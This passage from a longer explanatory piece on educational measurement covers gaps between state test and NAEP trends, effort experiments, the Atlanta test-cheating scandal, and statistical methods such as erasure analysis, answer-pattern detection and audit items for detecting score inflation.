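Steady differences between two tests cancel out when gains are compared, so Ho and Polikoff look for other explanations in differences that change over time. Passing rates are an exception because they depend on where each test sets its passing score, as Thiessen and colleagues' simulation showed. Comparing them can therefore show a gap even when students gain the same amount on both tests. Suppose every student gains 0.10 SD on both tests, and scores follow a bell curve. If half the students passed the state test before, its passing rate rises by four percentage points. If only 10% reached NAEP's passing score before, its passing rate rises by about two points. The state test seems to show twice as much progress because more students were just below its passing score.

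Teachers can make this worse by concentrating on students who are close to passing. Those students may learn more, but the passing rate will rise more than the average score. Comparing whole distributions, as Ho did, solves both problems. If the gap disappears when a researcher measures both gains in SD units, it came from the passing scores.

The gap of 0.05 SD does not depend on a single passing score, because Reardon and colleagues used the number of students in every score category that a state reports. They estimated the average and spread that best fit those counts. In Michigan, Minnesota and South Carolina, which also publish their actual averages, the estimated changes for 2022–24 typically differed from the published changes by about 0.02 SD.

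The students who take the two tests may also differ. Weaker students might begin to opt out of the state test but still take NAEP, which would raise the state average without any learning. If 5% of students stop taking the state test, and they would have scored one standard deviation (SD) below everyone else, the average rises by 0.05 SD. That would account for all of a typical two-year gap, but only once. To produce the same gap again, another 5% would have to drop out, and the researchers discarded state results with participation below 95%.

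Missing students can affect NAEP averages too, because schools excuse some students with disabilities and some who are still learning English. An earlier version of the study by reardon and colleagues used NAEP averages adjusted for these students. The adjusted averages differed little from the ordinary ones and correlated with them at about 0.99, so exclusions probably explain little of the recent gap. The most direct check would be to compare state and NAEP results from year to year for only the students who took both tests. This would remove any gap caused by missing students but leave any caused by inflation.

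### Effort on a test that does not count

Several experiments have measured how much low effort matters on a test like NAEP by paying some of the students who take it.

In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Monetary Incentives on Performance*, Braun, Kirsch and Yamamoto (2011) gave NAEP reading questions to about 2,600 high school seniors in 59 schools. They randomly assigned students to receive no payment, a fixed $20, or $5 plus $15 for a correct answer on each of two randomly chosen questions. Nobody knew about the money before the day of the test. The unpaid students averaged 289.2 points, according to the Fordham Institute, an education think tank. The fixed payment added 3.4 points and the payment for correct answers added 5.5. In *Study Finds NAEP Scores Rise When Students Are Paid*, Viadero (2010) reports a gain of at least 5 points for both payments, and a larger gap between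 Black and white students when students were offered money. Low effort can therefore distort comparisons between groups as well as the overall average.

*Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger effect. Tenth-graders in the United States and Shanghai answered 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international test. Just before the test, some of the American students received $25 in cash and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. They had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort. They scored 0.20 to 0.23 SD higher than unpaid students. They attempted more questions, especially toward the end, and got more of them right. An equivalent payment made no difference in Shanghai, where students may already have been trying as hard as they could. The American sample came from only two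 schools, so the exact figure may not hold for the whole country.

Paying students does not always improve their test performance. O'Neil, Sugrue and colleagues (1997), in *Final Report of Experimental Studies on Motivation and NAEP Test Performance*, tried cash, competition and certificates with students taking NAEP mathematics questions. Only eighth-graders paid for each correct answer clearly improved. A later experiment by O'Neil and other colleagues, *Monetary incentives for low stakes tests*, found that money did not raise twelfth-graders' performance.

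These experiments show that NAEP can understate what students know in a given year. But effort can explain a gap in trends only if it fell substantially on NAEP or rose substantially on the state test. The average gaps from 2009 to 2019 add up to about 0.25 SD, slightly more than the full effect of the payments in the two American schools. For effort on NAEP to account for all of that, students would have had to try as hard as the paid group at the start of the decade and as little as the unpaid group at the end. A sudden change in effort is more plausible. When a state attaches new consequences to its test, students may try harder on it within a year or two, as they seem to have done in Chicago, but they can't keep adding the same amount of effort every year.

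Researchers sometimes judge effort by skipped questions, very fast answers or a decline in performance toward the end of a test. Gneezy and colleagues warn that these signs also reflect ability, because a student may skip a question that is too hard. A better check would be to repeat the same payment experiment every few years with new students. If payment raised scores by more over time, effort on the unpaid test would be falling. If the effect of payment stayed the same while the gap between the state test and NAEP widened, falling effort on NAEP would not be the cause.

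Like a change in effort, a change in how students take the test could move scores without any change in learning. NAEP planned to give its 2026 tests mainly on schools' own devices, but to assign a sample of schools to use devices supplied by NAEP. Comparing the two groups should show whether the switch to schools' own devices affected scores.

### Different content

Differences in content are the hardest explanation to separate from inflation. States write their own standards, while NAEP follows a national framework, and neither covers everything the other does. If a state moves fractions to an earlier grade and its teachers follow, scores on the state test may rise because students have learned the new material, yet stay flat on a NAEP test that emphasizes something else.

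Part of the gap may come from differences in what the tests cover. Since 2015 the gap has been about 0.06 SD in fourth- and eighth-grade reading, compared with 0.03 SD in fourth-grade mathematics and 0.04 SD in eighth-grade mathematics. State and NAEP trends also tend to be less correlated in reading. Reardon and colleagues suggest this may be because state tests cover English language arts, which can include more than the reading comprehension that NAEP measures.

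A difference in content between NAEP and a state test does not by itself favor the state test. If teaching drifted at random, students would improve more on the topics NAEP emphasizes about as often as on those the state test emphasizes. A gap that keeps favoring the state tests suggests that teaching has moved toward them. Whether that is inflation depends on what the score is supposed to describe. If it is supposed to describe mastery of the state's standards, it matters whether teachers moved toward the standards as a whole or only toward the part that is tested.

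State tests can differ greatly from the standards they are meant to measure. Ho and Polikoff describe a 2011 analysis of 138 pairs of state standards and state tests. The tests overemphasized some parts of the standards, underemphasized others, and required less demanding thinking than the standards did. Some topics in the standards went untested year after year. In some cases, 20% to 25% of a test's content was not in the standards for that grade.

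An auditor could separate these possibilities by sorting the audit questions by topic and seeing where students improve.

| Where students improve on the audit test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| On topics throughout the state's standards, but not on other topics | The audit covers material that the state does not ask schools to teach |
| Only on topics that the state test usually includes | Teachers have shifted time away from the rest of the standards |
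| Hardly anywhere, even on topics that the state test includes | Coaching or cheating, unless effort on the audit test has fallen |

Only the pattern in the top row rules out inflation in the state's scores, and only if readers take those scores to cover just the state's standards. A parent who hears that reading scores have gone up probably thinks of reading in general. Sorting the questions also doesn't always give an answer, as Jacob found with the eighth-grade results in Texas.

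Theories of inflation predict that state scores will rise faster than NAEP scores mostly in the early years of a new test, as teachers learn what is on it, and that the gap will be smaller when the stakes fall. The recent averages do not clearly support either prediction. Many states had new tests by 2015, yet the gap grew from 0.036 SD in 2015–17 to 0.055 SD in 2017–19. The Every Student Succeeds Act then eased the pressure on most schools, according to Ho and Polikoff, but the gap was still 0.049 SD in 2022–24. These averages mix states with new and old tests and with different stakes, so testing either prediction fairly would require following each state from the year it introduced its test.

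## Why did the audit test not expose the cheating in Atlanta?

For years, teachers and principals in Atlanta falsified results on Georgia's state test. Over much of the same period, the city's scores on NAEP, the usual audit test, rose faster than the nation's, which seemed to confirm that Atlanta's schools were improving. Reporters and state officials uncovered the cheating by other means.

### Targets and bonuses

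Beverly Hall became superintendent in 1999 and ran the district by numerical targets. The targets were based on the Criterion-Referenced Competency Test (CRCT), a multiple-choice exam that Georgia also used to judge schools under the No Child Left Behind Act. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal* describes the incentives. If a school met 70% of its targets, every employee received a bonus of $50 to $2,000. Principals had three years to meet their targets or lose their jobs, and Hall replaced 90% of them during her tenure. She also received tens of thousands of dollars because of CRCT results.

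Each school's targets depended on its results the year before, so a false score raised the next target. Suppose 60% of a school's students can pass without cheating and the target is 65%. If the staff change enough answers to reach 65%, the next target might be 68%. If 60% of the next year's students can pass without cheating, the staff would then have to make up eight percentage points instead of five.

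Parks Middle School shows how far the cheating could go. Christopher Waller became principal in the fall of 2005. By the following spring, the share of eighth-graders who met the state's mathematics standard had risen from 24% to 86%. *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, by Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, describes how staff cheated. A teacher cut open the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied the tests, and resealed the plastic with a lighter. A few trusted teachers changed students' answers after the test. The school's testing coordinator would not have allowed it, so one year Waller took him to a "retirement lunch" to get him out of the building. A private investigator working for the district reported cheating at Parks in 2006, but the district took no action against Waller.

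### From suspicious gains to confessions

In December 2008, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published an investigation that looked for implausibly large gains and questioned some schools' scores. But a school can improve quickly for honest reasons, so the state examined the students' answer sheets.

The cheating investigation began with a mathematics retest that fifth-graders took in the summer of 2008. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive audit report* (2009) compared six suspect schools with a group of other schools, where students had changed an average of 0.75 answers from wrong to right. At five of the six suspect schools, the average ranged from 1.77 to 15.19. Atlanta's Deerwood Academy averaged 3.44.

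The state then had answer sheets checked for erasures from the spring 2009 tests at every elementary and middle school in Georgia, and released the results in February 2010. Atlanta's own inquiry found some problems but produced no confessions. Governor Sonny Perdue called that inquiry "woefully inadequate" and appointed Wilson, Bowers and Hyde as special investigators. They and their staff conducted more than 2,100 interviews.

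Their report of June 2011 confirmed cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. It named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed. Staff at one school had held a weekend party to change answers. A child at another school passed despite sitting under a desk and refusing to take the test. The investigators found organized misconduct as far back as 2001 and concluded that Hall knew or should have known about the cheating, which she denied.

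In 2013 a grand jury indicted 35 educators, including Hall. Prosecutors charged them under Georgia's racketeering law, which is better known from cases against organized crime. Mitchell (2017), in *A Cheating Scandal Rocked Atlanta*, explains that prosecutors treated the cheating as a conspiracy because some educators had received bonuses and raises based on false scores. Twenty-one defendants pleaded guilty, and two, including Hall, died before trial. In April 2015 a jury convicted 11 of the remaining 12.

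The appeals lasted another nine years. Education Week (2018) reported that the first two defendants were about to go to prison after the US Supreme Court declined to hear their case. In July 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the last five apologized and gave up their appeals, and in return the judge dropped their prison sentences. Their convictions stand, but some people still dispute them. *The Case of Shani Robinson Wrongly Accused of Cheating in Atlanta* (Ravitch, 2024) sides with a former first-grade teacher who had to admit guilt publicly as part of the deal.

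### How erasure analysis works

An erased pencil mark leaves a smudge that a scanner can detect. Software compares the erased and final answers with the answer key and counts how many answers each student changed from wrong to right. An analyst then compares each class's average number of these changes with the state average for the same grade and subject.

Gregory Cizek, a testing specialist who advised the investigators, said that students normally change only one or two answers from wrong to right on a 40-question test, but some classes in Atlanta averaged 15 (Samuels, 2011, *Report Details 'Culture of Cheating' in Atlanta Schools*).

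To see how improbable that is, suppose the state average is 1.5 changes per student, with a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure). Class averages vary less than individual students do, because students who erase a lot and students who erase little partly cancel out. For a class of 25, the standard deviation of the average is 2/√25 = 0.4. A class that averages 15 changes is therefore

(15 − 1.5) / 0.4 ≈ 34

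standard deviations above the state average. Georgia flagged any class more than three standard deviations above it, which in this example means an average of more than 2.7 changes. If class averages follow a bell curve, chance alone would put about one class in 740 over that line. Wilson and colleagues give the odds as one in 370, a figure that also counts classes equally far below the average. Many Atlanta classes were between 20 and 60 standard deviations above it, and the highest figure was 53.

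A single flagged class is weak evidence of cheating. Georgia has thousands of classes, so a few will be flagged by chance, and a class could also be flagged because its teacher insists that students check their work. But at Parks the state flagged 51 of 57 classes, where chance would be unlikely to produce even one. The state flagged more than a fifth of classes in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

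The share of flagged classes at Parks fell from 89.5% to 4% in 2010, after press coverage and with state monitors in some schools. Yet the investigators concluded that cheating continued there that year, so a school with few flagged classes may still have cheated.

Erasure counts also can't show who changed the answers. Hall sent the names of about 100 educators to the state licensing board based on these counts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reports that the investigators called this "unconscionable" because someone other than the classroom teacher could easily have changed the answers. The investigators used the counts to decide whom to interview.

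### Finding suspicious answers without erasures

Erasures don't reveal cheating when students learn the answers before or during the test, because those students have nothing to erase. Some Atlanta teachers pointed to the right answer on a student's desk or gave it away with their tone of voice while reading a question aloud. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) developed a method for detecting cheating that needs only students' scores and final answers, and applied it to Chicago's elementary schools.

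The method first looks for a jump in scores that does not last. Students who really learned more should keep much of their gain the next year, while a gain from altered answers should vanish unless someone cheats for them again. Jacob and Levitt rank each class's gain among all classes, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and do the same for the gain those students make a year later. They combine the ranks as

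(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

A class in the middle both years scores 0.5. If a class ranks at 0.98 this year and its students rank at 0.05 the next, it scores about 1.86, close to the maximum of 2.

They then examine the answers themselves. They use each student's other test scores and background to estimate how likely the student was to choose each option on each question. A class looks suspicious if many students give the same improbable run of answers, or if their answers agree too closely across the whole test. It also looks suspicious if their answers agree closely on a few questions but not on the others, or if students miss easy questions and get hard ones right.

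Jacob and Levitt describe a class in which more than half the students gave identical answers to nine questions in a row near the end of the test. The class gained 1.7 grade levels that year, compared with an average of 0.9, and its scores fell the year after. The few students who didn't give the identical answers made ordinary gains in both years.

Either sign can occur by chance, so the estimate of cheating depends on how often they occur together. If 50 of 1,000 classes had suspicious score changes and 50 had suspicious answers, only two or three classes (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05) would have both by chance. If 30 had both, cheating would probably account for about 27 of them, although nobody could be certain which. The real calculation, which allows for some natural link between the two signs, estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each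 year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses subtler cheating, such as giving students extra time.

### Why did Atlanta's NAEP scores rise?

Hall had pushed for Atlanta to be one of the first cities to receive its own NAEP results, according to Education Week (2013). These are the gains to 2009 reported in *A Preliminary Analysis of Atlanta's Performance on the National Assessment* (Stedman, 2011).

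| Subject and grade | Period | Atlanta's scores | Atlanta's gain | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 2002–09 | 195 to 209 | 14 | 3 |
| Reading, grade 8 | 2002–09 | 236 to 250 | 14 | −1 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 2003–09 | 216 to 225 | 9 | 5 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 2003–09 | 244 to 259 | 15 | 6 |

NAEP reading scores have a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, so a 14-point gain is about 0.4 standard deviations. That is far more than Texas gained in fourth-grade reading in the 1990s. By 2011, Atlanta's gain in eighth-grade mathematics had reached 22 points, according to Rough Draft Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools report large gains on national assessment* (2011).

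Tampering with NAEP would have been hard because outsiders give the test. Samuels notes that the state's inquiry did not suggest anyone had compromised it. A separate federal investigation found no evidence of cheating on NAEP, according to an opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

Hall defended her record by claiming that the NAEP gains lent credence to the "dramatic" increases on the state test (Mariano, 2011, *Former APS head Beverly Hall says national test proves real gains*). But her argument compared only the direction of the two gains, not their size. A steady citywide rise of 14 or 15 points on NAEP doesn't show that the gains were real at a school where the share of students meeting the mathematics standard jumped by 62 percentage points in a year.

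The simplest explanation for the NAEP gains is that many students were learning more while some of their teachers cheated. Michael Casserly, who led an association of big-city school districts, took this view in Education Week (2011), though his association had earlier praised Hall. Bellwether's *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains* (2015) makes the same argument and points out that Atlanta outpaced both Georgia and the average large city. Scores also kept rising after Hall left and the cheating became public. Fourth-grade mathematics rose another five points between 2011 and 2013, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Gains Since 2003 in Eighth Grade NAEP Scores* reports smaller gains elsewhere. If Hall's staff had been manipulating NAEP, scores should have fallen after she left.

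Stedman is more skeptical. He calls most of the gains small compared with NAEP's 500-point scale, but the full scale is a poor standard because, as he acknowledges, no city scores near either end of it. His own figures show Atlanta closing about half of its gap with the nation in reading. He argues more convincingly that some gains were unusual. Eleven of the 15 points gained in eighth-grade mathematics came between 2005 and 2007, and the eighth-grade reading gain was more than six times the average for the other cities in the program. He suspects intensive test drilling but offers no direct evidence of it from Atlanta's classrooms. He is right that the students still had far to go, since more than half of Atlanta's eighth-graders scored below NAEP's "basic" level in mathematics in 2009.

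A change in who took the test could also have raised the average. Stedman reports that Perdue, who sat on NAEP's governing board, alluded to irregularities in how Atlanta's students were chosen. Official reports, however, showed that few students had been excluded. Excluding another 5% of students who would have scored one standard deviation below the rest would raise the average by less than two points.

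The city's population may have changed too. By 2013, students from low-income families were further behind their classmates than they had been in 2003. An influx of better-off families could explain this, but so could better-off students improving faster. If low-income students score 30 points below the others, their share of enrollment would have to fall by 47 percentage points for population change alone to raise the average by 14 points. Changes in who was tested could explain part of Atlanta's gain, but probably not most of it.

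NAEP did not reveal the cheating at schools such as Parks because its results described the whole district, "not this school or that school", as Cornelia Orr, executive director of NAEP's governing board, said in Fox News' *Urban school students do better in reading, math*. If one school in ten falsely raised its average by half a standard deviation, the district's average would rise by 0.05 SD. Nobody would notice a rise that small, because it is no more than the ordinary two-year gap between state tests and NAEP.

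The cheating in Atlanta was much more widespread than that. Investigators confirmed it in 44 schools, in a district with 90 elementary and middle schools. If each of the 44 had the same false gain, the district's average would have been about a quarter of a standard deviation too high, which a careful comparison with NAEP might have detected. But comparing gains reveals only growth in cheating. Any inflation already present in 2002, when Atlanta's NAEP results began, would have canceled out, and the investigators traced misconduct back to 2001.

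### The students whose answers were changed

A city's average can also rise while some students fall behind. Tim Sass, an economist at Georgia State University, and two doctoral students used the erasure data to estimate that adults had probably changed the answers of 7,064 students. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, they found that these students lost between a quarter and half of a typical middle schooler's annual gain in reading and English because of the cheating. That loss is one to two times the difference between having a novice and a veteran teacher for a year. The evidence for mathematics was mixed, and they found little effect on attendance or behavior.

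One likely cause is that a false passing score hides a student's need for help. Wilson and colleagues found that some children had missed out on special educational assistance because their reported scores were too high.

The count of 7,064 is an estimate, since honest students also erase answers. Atlanta Public Schools' *CRCT Erasure Analysis and Ongoing Remediation Update* lists 3,728 affected students who were still enrolled. Each had at least five erasures, and fewer than half had ten or more. The district describes the harm as moderate and uneven. Mitchell summarizes later work by Sass and his colleagues, which found preliminary evidence that students with ten or more changed answers were less likely to graduate. Atlanta spent $7.5 million on tutoring and other support, but the program began six years after most of the cheating and had little or no effect on grades or attendance.

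### Retesting the same students

An audit can catch cheating in a single classroom if it tests the same students soon afterward. Chicago tried this in spring 2002, as *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes. Jacob and Levitt helped the district choose 117 classrooms to retest three to four weeks after the main exam. Specially trained staff from the district's central office gave a different version of the test and guarded the answer sheets.

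Some of the classrooms had both large gains and suspicious answers. Others had large gains but ordinary answers, which suggested good teaching, and a third group was chosen at random. In reading, the most suspicious classrooms lost an average of 16.2 points on the retest, more than the 15 or so points a typical student gained in a year. The classrooms that seemed to have good teachers gained slightly, and the randomly chosen ones lost 2.3 points in reading and mathematics combined. All the students knew that the retest did not count, so lower effort can't explain why the suspicious classrooms lost so much more. The contrast in mathematics was similar but smaller.

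Because the retest was another version of the same exam, it could also help separate cheating from coaching. Coached students should still do well on it, but students whose teacher filled in the answers should not. Cheating is the more likely cause if a gain disappears on a guarded retest, while coaching or a shift in class time is more likely if the gain remains on the retest but does not appear on a broader test such as NAEP.

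Retests are expensive, however, and the budget covered only some of the classrooms that looked suspicious. They also can't show who cheated or how. Establishing that takes answer sheets, records and interviews. Cizek argues that an independent body with no stake in the results should do this work. In Chicago, the district used the retest results to open investigations into 29 classrooms.

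## Can changing the questions keep a test honest?

Chicago's retest used a second version of an exam the students had already taken. Testing specialists call each version a form, and two forms are parallel if they measure the same thing with different questions. Many testing programs write a new form every year. In the 1980s, some districts reused one form for years, so a teacher could teach the answers. New forms make that much harder, but teachers can still do plenty of coaching, and staff can still change answers after the test. Erasure analysis is used to detect those changes.

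### Why some questions come back

No two forms of a test are equally hard. If students average 28 out of 40 one year and 26 the next, they may know less, or the new questions may be harder. To tell which, a state looks at linking questions, which are questions it has repeated from last year.

Suppose a state repeats ten of its 40 questions. Last year's students got 60% of those ten right, and this year's get 70%. On the 30 new questions, this year's students get 60% right, the same share that last year's students got on the 30 questions the state dropped. Under standard linking, the state treats the ten repeated questions as a fair sample of what students know, so it concludes that students have improved and that the new questions are harder than the old ones. If students had improved only on the new questions, the state would have concluded that those were easier and reported no gain. As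 Koretz and Béguin explain, the other 30 questions affect how schools and students compare with each other, but only the repeated questions determine the state's overall gain.

This works as long as the linking questions stay equally hard from year to year for students who know the same amount. If teachers have coached students on those ten questions, or on similar ones, the questions can become easier, and the state then counts the effect as a gain in mathematics. It also rates the 30 new questions as harder than they are, which builds the inflation into the scale for later years.

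Kentucky's KIRIS test, which used some questions two or three times, showed signs of this. Koretz and Barron checked whether new questions were harder, relative to reused ones, in the schools with the largest gains. They found no such pattern in reading but a modest one in three of four mathematics comparisons. Koretz and Béguin think this probably understates the problem, because the new questions resembled the old ones and coaching may have helped with both. A state could repeat fewer questions, but its linking error would then grow.

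### What happened when a district changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that used one commercial multiple-choice test through spring 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 of the district's schools, where teachers had been preparing students for the new one.

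The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 4.3 is typical of students in the third month of fourth grade, and a school year counts as ten months. The district tested in spring, when the national average for third-graders was 3.7. The table shows the median school's score.

| Year | Test | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last year of official use | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 | 3.0 |
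| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed and had recovered by 1990. A district that changes its test every few years may see this happen repeatedly, which specialists call the sawtooth pattern because of the shape it makes on a graph.

The pattern does not prove inflation. Students may do badly on a new test because the layout is unfamiliar, and this district's new test also used a more recent and stronger national sample for comparison. The recovery in scores might reflect real learning. But if the third-graders of 1990 had known as much mathematics as the new test suggested, they should have done about as well on the old test as the third-graders of 1986, and they scored four months lower. When the researchers rescored the old test against a more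 recent national sample, the median fell to 3.7, six months below the result on the new test.

The district also scored 3.7 in the first year of the new test, so that year's score may have been a better guide to how much mathematics students knew than the higher scores before and after it. The comparison is rough because the two tests calculate grade equivalents differently.

Reading scores never recovered on the new test, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both reading tests. So in this district the gap between the tests was large in mathematics, where scores had recovered, but close to zero in reading. The gap also varied widely between schools. One school scored more than three years lower on the old mathematics test than on the new one, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower.

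A new form of the district's current test would not have shown any of this. Koretz and colleagues gave a parallel form of it to 136 students a few weeks after the official testing, and the median student scored at the 78th percentile in mathematics both times. About 750 other students took both the current test and the old one in the same year, and their median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on the current test and the 51st on the old one. Another group took a specially written test that matched the current one in content but used other formats, including open-ended questions. They scored 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics, even after the researchers adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts.

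The parallel form also helps answer Phelps, who blames poor security for most score inflation and complains that the study is hard to check because it names neither the district nor the tests. If teachers had leaked the exact questions or corrected the answer sheets, scores should have dropped on the parallel form. Low effort on a test that didn't count should have lowered them too. Practice from the official test could have hidden a small drop, but probably not one of 16 percentile points.

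A critic in the Nonpartisan Education Review argues that the stakes in this study weren't high even by the standards of the time. The district published each school's scores, but the researchers say only that people there perceived the test as high-stakes. If the critic is right, fairly little pressure produced the gap.

### New questions of a familiar kind

Coaching on old test forms carries over to new ones because the forms look alike. Sometimes the test writers lack the time, money or imagination to vary them, and sometimes they repeat themselves on purpose because similar forms are easier to link. Koretz and Béguin describe work at the Educational Testing Service on templates for generating close variants of a question. In a study of mathematics questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, test-takers generally found close variants easier than questions that shared the mathematics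 but not the style.

The repeated detail can be small. A test writer who needs a graph of a straight line may always draw one that slopes upward and crosses the vertical axis above zero. Students who have practiced only on such lines will do well every year, and nobody will find out whether they can read a line that slopes down. Scoring guides can have the same effect. A teacher quoted in a study of Vermont's testing program said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

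Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013), in *The roots of score inflation*, looked for such openings in the New York and Massachusetts state tests. Their framework describes how a test's content narrows in stages. Officials decide which parts of a subject go into the state's standards, and test writers decide which standards to test and how often. The wording of a standard limits the choice of questions, and the writers' habits limit it further. For example, a standard might require students to rotate, move and enlarge shapes on a grid, while the test questions only ever involve rotating one.

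Some of New York's standards, such as one about the angles formed when a line crosses two parallel lines, were so specific that they nearly described a test question. A comparable Massachusetts standard covered measuring several kinds of shapes and solids, which gave teachers much less information about what would be on the test.

Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, examined answers to individual questions in three states and found that students did better on questions about standards that had taken up more of the test in earlier years. This pattern would appear if teachers taught to the test, but it could also appear if test writers favored standards that teachers would emphasize anyway.

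Evidence on change over time is harder to dismiss. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites two such studies. In one, schools improved more on the more "teachable" questions, especially schools with disadvantaged students. The other found that racial gaps in New York's mathematics scores had narrowed because Black and Hispanic students improved on questions about predictably tested standards.

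### Putting the audit inside the test

Koretz and Béguin propose a self-monitoring test, which consists mostly of ordinary questions but also contains some audit items that avoid the patterns teachers have learned to expect. Some audit items cover content that the test usually leaves out, while others cover the usual content in an unusual way. For example, an audit item on the Pythagorean theorem could allow calculators and have an answer that isn't a whole number, so that memorizing the 3:4:5 ratio would not help.

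Mixing audit items into the regular test avoids several problems with a separate audit test. The same students answer both kinds of question on the same day, and they have no reason to try less hard on the audit items if they can't tell them apart from the others.

The designers first have to settle what the score is supposed to describe, and people disagree about this. Soon after the No Child Left Behind Act passed, NAEP's governing board asked a panel how to use NAEP to check state results. The panel decided that any growth on NAEP should confirm a state's gains, because the tests differed in format, difficulty and other ways. Koretz and Béguin think this confuses the design of a test with the knowledge it is meant to measure. If students can do fractions only in the state's format, an audit test can reveal this by using a different format, so the difference in format is not a reason to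 dismiss the gap between the tests.

They describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit items enter the test.

| When the audit items enter | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the test's first year, with the same items every year | The first results show how hard the items are before any coaching | Nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn the audit items |
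| In the first year, in several sets that take turns | Teachers have more trouble preparing students for them | The state needs more items and must still guess at the patterns |
| After a few years | The writers can study old forms and test-preparation books | Inflation from before that point is hard to measure |
| Some in the first year and more later | The early items help put the later ones on the same scale | The audit takes up more of the test |
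| After a few years, with a trial in another state or district | Students not preparing for this test show how hard the items are | The trial is costly, and the outside schools have little to gain from it |

### Calculating the gap

When audit items are present from the start, the analysis can use a standard model of how students answer questions:

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

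Here θ is the student's proficiency, β is the question's difficulty, γ is the chance of guessing correctly, and α is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones.

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, so γ is 0.25, and α is 1. A student whose proficiency equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. If the student's proficiency rises by 0.5, the chance rises to about 72%.

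Suppose that ordinary questions and audit items start out equally hard for this student. Real learning should raise the success rate on both to 72%. If the rate rises to 72% on the ordinary questions but stays at 62.5% on the audit items, no single value of θ fits both results. The results fit if θ has not changed and the ordinary questions have become easier by 0.5, which is the estimate of inflation. With real data, analysts test whether the model fits better when the difficulty of the linking questions can change from one year to the next.

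If the audit items are added later, there is no uncoached first year to compare with. A gap between the two kinds of question could mean inflation, or just that the audit items are harder. Koretz and Béguin suggest comparing the gap across groups of students or schools. Suppose students whose teachers had the most reason to coach them get 70% of the ordinary questions right and 55% of the audit items, while other students get 72% and 62%. The gaps are 15 and 10 points. The difficulty of the audit items may explain ten points in each group, but the extra five in the first group need another explanation.

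This comparison can show whose scores are more inflated, but not how much inflation there is in total. If every teacher in the state coached equally well, it would show no difference, even though scores were inflated.

### Three trials in New York

New York was a good place to try the idea because its mathematics scores had risen much faster on the state test than on NAEP. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents had publicly called the results misleading. According to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*, officials asked the contractor, McGraw-Hill, to cover more topics and make the test less predictable. They also let Koretz and colleagues try out audit items in grades 4, 7 and 8. Because the inflation was already known, the trials tested only whether audit items could detect it.

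In one trial, the researchers put six audit items into each form of a field test, which the state used to try out new questions on small random samples of students. In another, they put up to four in each form of the real test. The remaining trial was unplanned. The state had lengthened its test and added questions on standards it had never tested before, so the researchers treated those questions as audit items. This gave them far more students and more items, but the contractor had chosen the questions.

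For each student, they subtracted the share of audit items answered correctly from the share of ordinary questions answered correctly. They then looked at students who had missed the "proficient" score by three points or fewer the year before, since teachers have the strongest incentive to coach them.

In fourth grade, all seven forms that gave usable results showed a larger gap for students who had just missed the proficient score. The difference was statistically significant on every form, and on six of them a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Results for students from low-income families were weaker and less consistent. In the trial with the most data, the effect of low income was about a third as large as the effect of just missing the proficient score.

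The results in the other grades were less encouraging. Most of the seventh-grade audit items were barely harder than the ordinary questions, which suggests that they weren't working as audits. The researchers had changed as little as possible about many of their items, so that only the unfamiliar detail could explain a difference, and they may have changed too little. In eighth grade, the trial based on newly tested standards also found almost no gap. The researchers suspect that the state had made the whole test less predictable, so that the audit items no longer stood out. If so, the reform had worked, but an audit that failed to detect inflation would also find almost no gap.

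Most of the known biases made inflation harder to find. Students may not have tried hard on the field test, and four or six items say little about any one student. Subtracting one score from another makes this worse, because what the two scores share cancels out and most of the error remains. If two scores have the same spread, the reliability of their difference is

((r₁ + r₂)/2 − r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂),

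where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. With invented but plausible values of 0.85 for the ordinary questions, 0.35 for the audit items and 0.50 for the correlation, the result is only 0.20. In New York it was usually lower still. Five of the eight fourth-grade forms reached 0.10, and only two forms in the other grades did.

Two other features of the study may have made the results look stronger. The main results leave out forms with reliability below 0.05, and few of the results on those forms were statistically significant. The method also assumes that, without coaching, the gap would be about the same for students near the passing score as for everyone else. That may not be true if the audit items are simply harder. In the model above, raising a question's difficulty by one unit lowers the chance of a correct answer by about 18 percentage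 points for a student of middling proficiency but only about five for a very strong student, who gets both versions right most of the time. This could explain part of the fourth-grade effect.

### Would another method work better?

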